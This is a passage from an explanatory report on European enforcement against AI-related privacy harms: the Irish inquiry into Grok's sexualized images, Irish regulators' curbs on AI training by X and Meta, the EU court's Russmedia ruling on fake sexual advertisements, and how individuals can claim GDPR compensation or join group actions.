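The Irish inquiry began about a month after X's second change, though the Data Protection Commission had been in contact with the company since the first press reports. The inquiry covers the GDPR's basic principles (Article 5) and its rules on legal basis (Article 6), built-in safeguards (Article 25) and assessing risks in advance (Article 35). The last two matter most here. If X released the feature without a proper assessment, it broke the law on the day of release, whatever users did with it afterwards. The inquiry could end with a fine and binding orders for the whole EU, but the Data Protection Commission had announced no decision by early December.

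Other European authorities could have moved sooner. The GDPR lets any national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's authority leads supervision of the company. Italy's Garante issued a non-binding public warning on 8 January.

*X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) notes that the European debate had mostly concerned the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, although the chatbot was part of the site, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She thinks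 the scandal raises the question of whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the ones it has.

On 3 December she still treated the European Commission's case as undecided. She doubts that regulators will get results over disinformation if they cannot get them over images of abused children, where nobody disputes the law. She seems right about speed but may be too pessimistic about the outcome, since the Commission has to build a case that survives an appeal. The Garante's experience with OpenAI shows what happens when a case does not.

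The French proceedings are criminal. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, who owns X, for questioning in April, and he did not attend. The Amsterdam order came from a private suit by Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works against online abuse. xAI faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeys. Offlimits obtained the enforceable order less than three months after the scandal began, faster than any of the European regulators.

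### One regulator for 27 countries

The Irish authority oversees the EU-wide conduct of any company whose main European office is in Dublin. This arrangement is the strongest argument that one regulator can protect millions of people at once, and the authority's record on AI training partly supports it.

In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to. In August the authority took X to the Irish High Court for training Grok on European users' posts. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of data collected since May, and it later made that commitment permanent. In November 2026 the authority asked X to stop training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and X confirmed that it had stopped, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator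 Request*, which relays a POLITICO report. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* also reports the halt. The people concerned had probably never dealt with Grok Bot, so they could hardly have objected themselves.

None of these cases required a fine or a final decision. Most supervision of this kind happens in correspondence between officials and companies, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) gives the Data Protection Commission's own account of five years of it. The Commission's requests work because X and Meta have large European businesses and expect to deal with the same officials again. But when a company and a regulator settle a matter by letter, outsiders have little to examine, and a narrator whose recordings were at stake may never learn what they agreed.

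A single regulator's decision to permit something applies just as widely. Meta began training its AI in May 2025, after the Irish authority had reviewed its plans and obtained clearer notices and an easier objection form. People in 27 countries who disagreed had to use the form to object or go to court, and a court in Cologne rejected the challenge brought there.

Formal decisions take longer and are less likely to stand. The Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to China. By June 2026 it was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). In September it fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). Both fines are much larger than anything Clearview owes, but Irish law requires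 a court to confirm a fine before the authority can collect it, and companies appeal most of the large ones. At the start of 2026 the authority had collected about €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines.

Delay is common elsewhere too. noyb, which has filed complaints with authorities across Europe since 2018, lists 890 cases on its website, and 408 are still pending.

### Fake advertisements with real photographs

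In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site. The advertisement presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and a first court awarded her €7,000. A second court overturned the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement and had removed it promptly.

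In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the advertising site Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in its advertisements, jointly with whoever placed them. Russmedia published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms reserved the right to copy, change and pass on their content. A controller cannot avoid its GDPR obligations by relying on the rules that shield hosting companies from liability for what their users post.

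The Court set out what such a site has to do before it publishes an advertisement:

1. identify advertisements that contain specially protected data, such as data about a person's sex life;
2. check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person shown in it;
3. if not, refuse to publish it unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another exception in the GDPR.

It must also take security measures to make such advertisements harder to copy. The information about the Romanian woman was false, but it still counted as data about her sex life.

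This is a much heavier duty than any platform would have under the NO FAKES bill, where the person copied has to find each replica and report it. It could help many victims of sexual deepfakes, who usually learn about an image after strangers have seen it. But everyone else who advertises also has to show identification, because a site has no other way to check who they are, and some people have good reasons to advertise anonymously. A small site may prefer to refuse any doubtful advertisement, and critics of NO FAKES worry about the same incentive.

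The ruling would help the Dublin narrator less. A mattress endorsement contains no specially protected data, so the duty to check in advance does not clearly apply. The narrator could still argue that the video platform is a joint controller of the three clips and needs its own legal basis for showing them. It is uncertain whether a general video platform is similar enough to a classified site for this argument to succeed, but most large platforms' terms reserve rights much like Russmedia's, and the Court gave those terms considerable weight.

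So far, the EU has dealt with large-scale fake endorsements under the Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, the European Commission said that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had reached Europeans billions of times, and that some used AI to imitate public figures who appeared to recommend investments. It accused Meta of failing to detect the fake accounts behind the advertisements and of giving users poor tools for reporting them. This provisional finding came more than two and a half years after proceedings began in April 2024, and Meta can still reply. Meta has offered European public figures who opt in a face-matching tool for detecting such advertisements, which it had kept out of Illinois. That is a fairly good result for the GDPR, which sets conditions on face scanning instead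 of requiring a signed release from everyone whose face the software scans.

### What individuals recover

GDPR fines go to the state, so people who want compensation have to claim it under Article 82, which covers financial loss and other harm, such as distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must show that the breach caused them damage, although the damage need not be serious. It has also held that awards should compensate people without punishing the company. An Illinois claimant, by contrast, can recover $1,000 or more without showing any loss beyond the violation.

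| Court | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin Circuit Court, 2023 | An employer showed colleagues security footage of a worker, who was mocked for it | €2,000 |
| Germany's Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Strangers scraped Facebook users' data and published them | About €100 suggested for loss of control alone |
| EU General Court, 2025 | The European Commission's website sent a man's IP address to Meta in the US | €400, under parallel rules for EU institutions |
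| Leipzig Regional Court, 2025 | Meta tracked a Facebook user on other websites | €5,000 |

The Dublin worker's case is the closest to a misuse of likeness, so €2,000 is perhaps a fair guess at what the narrator could expect for distress over the fake endorsements. Manfred Lehmann received twice that in Berlin, where the judges started from a licence fee. Claimants without evidence of distress can expect closer to the German €100, about what Facebook paid per member of the Illinois class.

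American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment for damages if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction, but they generally refuse to collect a foreign government's penalty. In principle, a Greek citizen with a judgment against Clearview could therefore pursue the company in New York, while the Greek authority could not collect its fine there. An award of €2,000 would be too small to justify the effort, so claimants would need to act as a group.

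Group claims are harder to bring in Europe than in Illinois. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, from suing Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users under the older British data protection law. Lloyd sought the same sum for each user, but the court held that each would have to prove their own damage. The German ruling on Facebook gives more support to uniform awards. The scraping affected about six million people in Germany, so €100 each would total €600 million if everyone claimed.

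Since June 2023, an EU directive has required every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups. noyb obtained that status and started its first group action project in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025 out now!*. The target is CRIF, a credit reference agency that obtained people's addresses from marketing firms. Austria's Supreme Court ruled that this broke the purpose limitation rule, according to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, and noyb says the ruling clears the way for a claim on behalf of millions. noyb filed the first suit, seeking an injunction, on 9 June 2026, according to Kronen Zeitung's *Datenschützer planen Klage gegen Kreditauskunftei* (2026).

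A case over scraped recordings could use the same argument about purpose, but the directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A Facebook user whose photographs a company scraped fits that definition, but an audiobook narrator who made the recordings for a living may not. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit to claim compensation for them, but only where national law allows it, and each narrator would have to sign up. Irish rules against outsiders funding other people's lawsuits would make it difficult to pay for such a case in Dublin.
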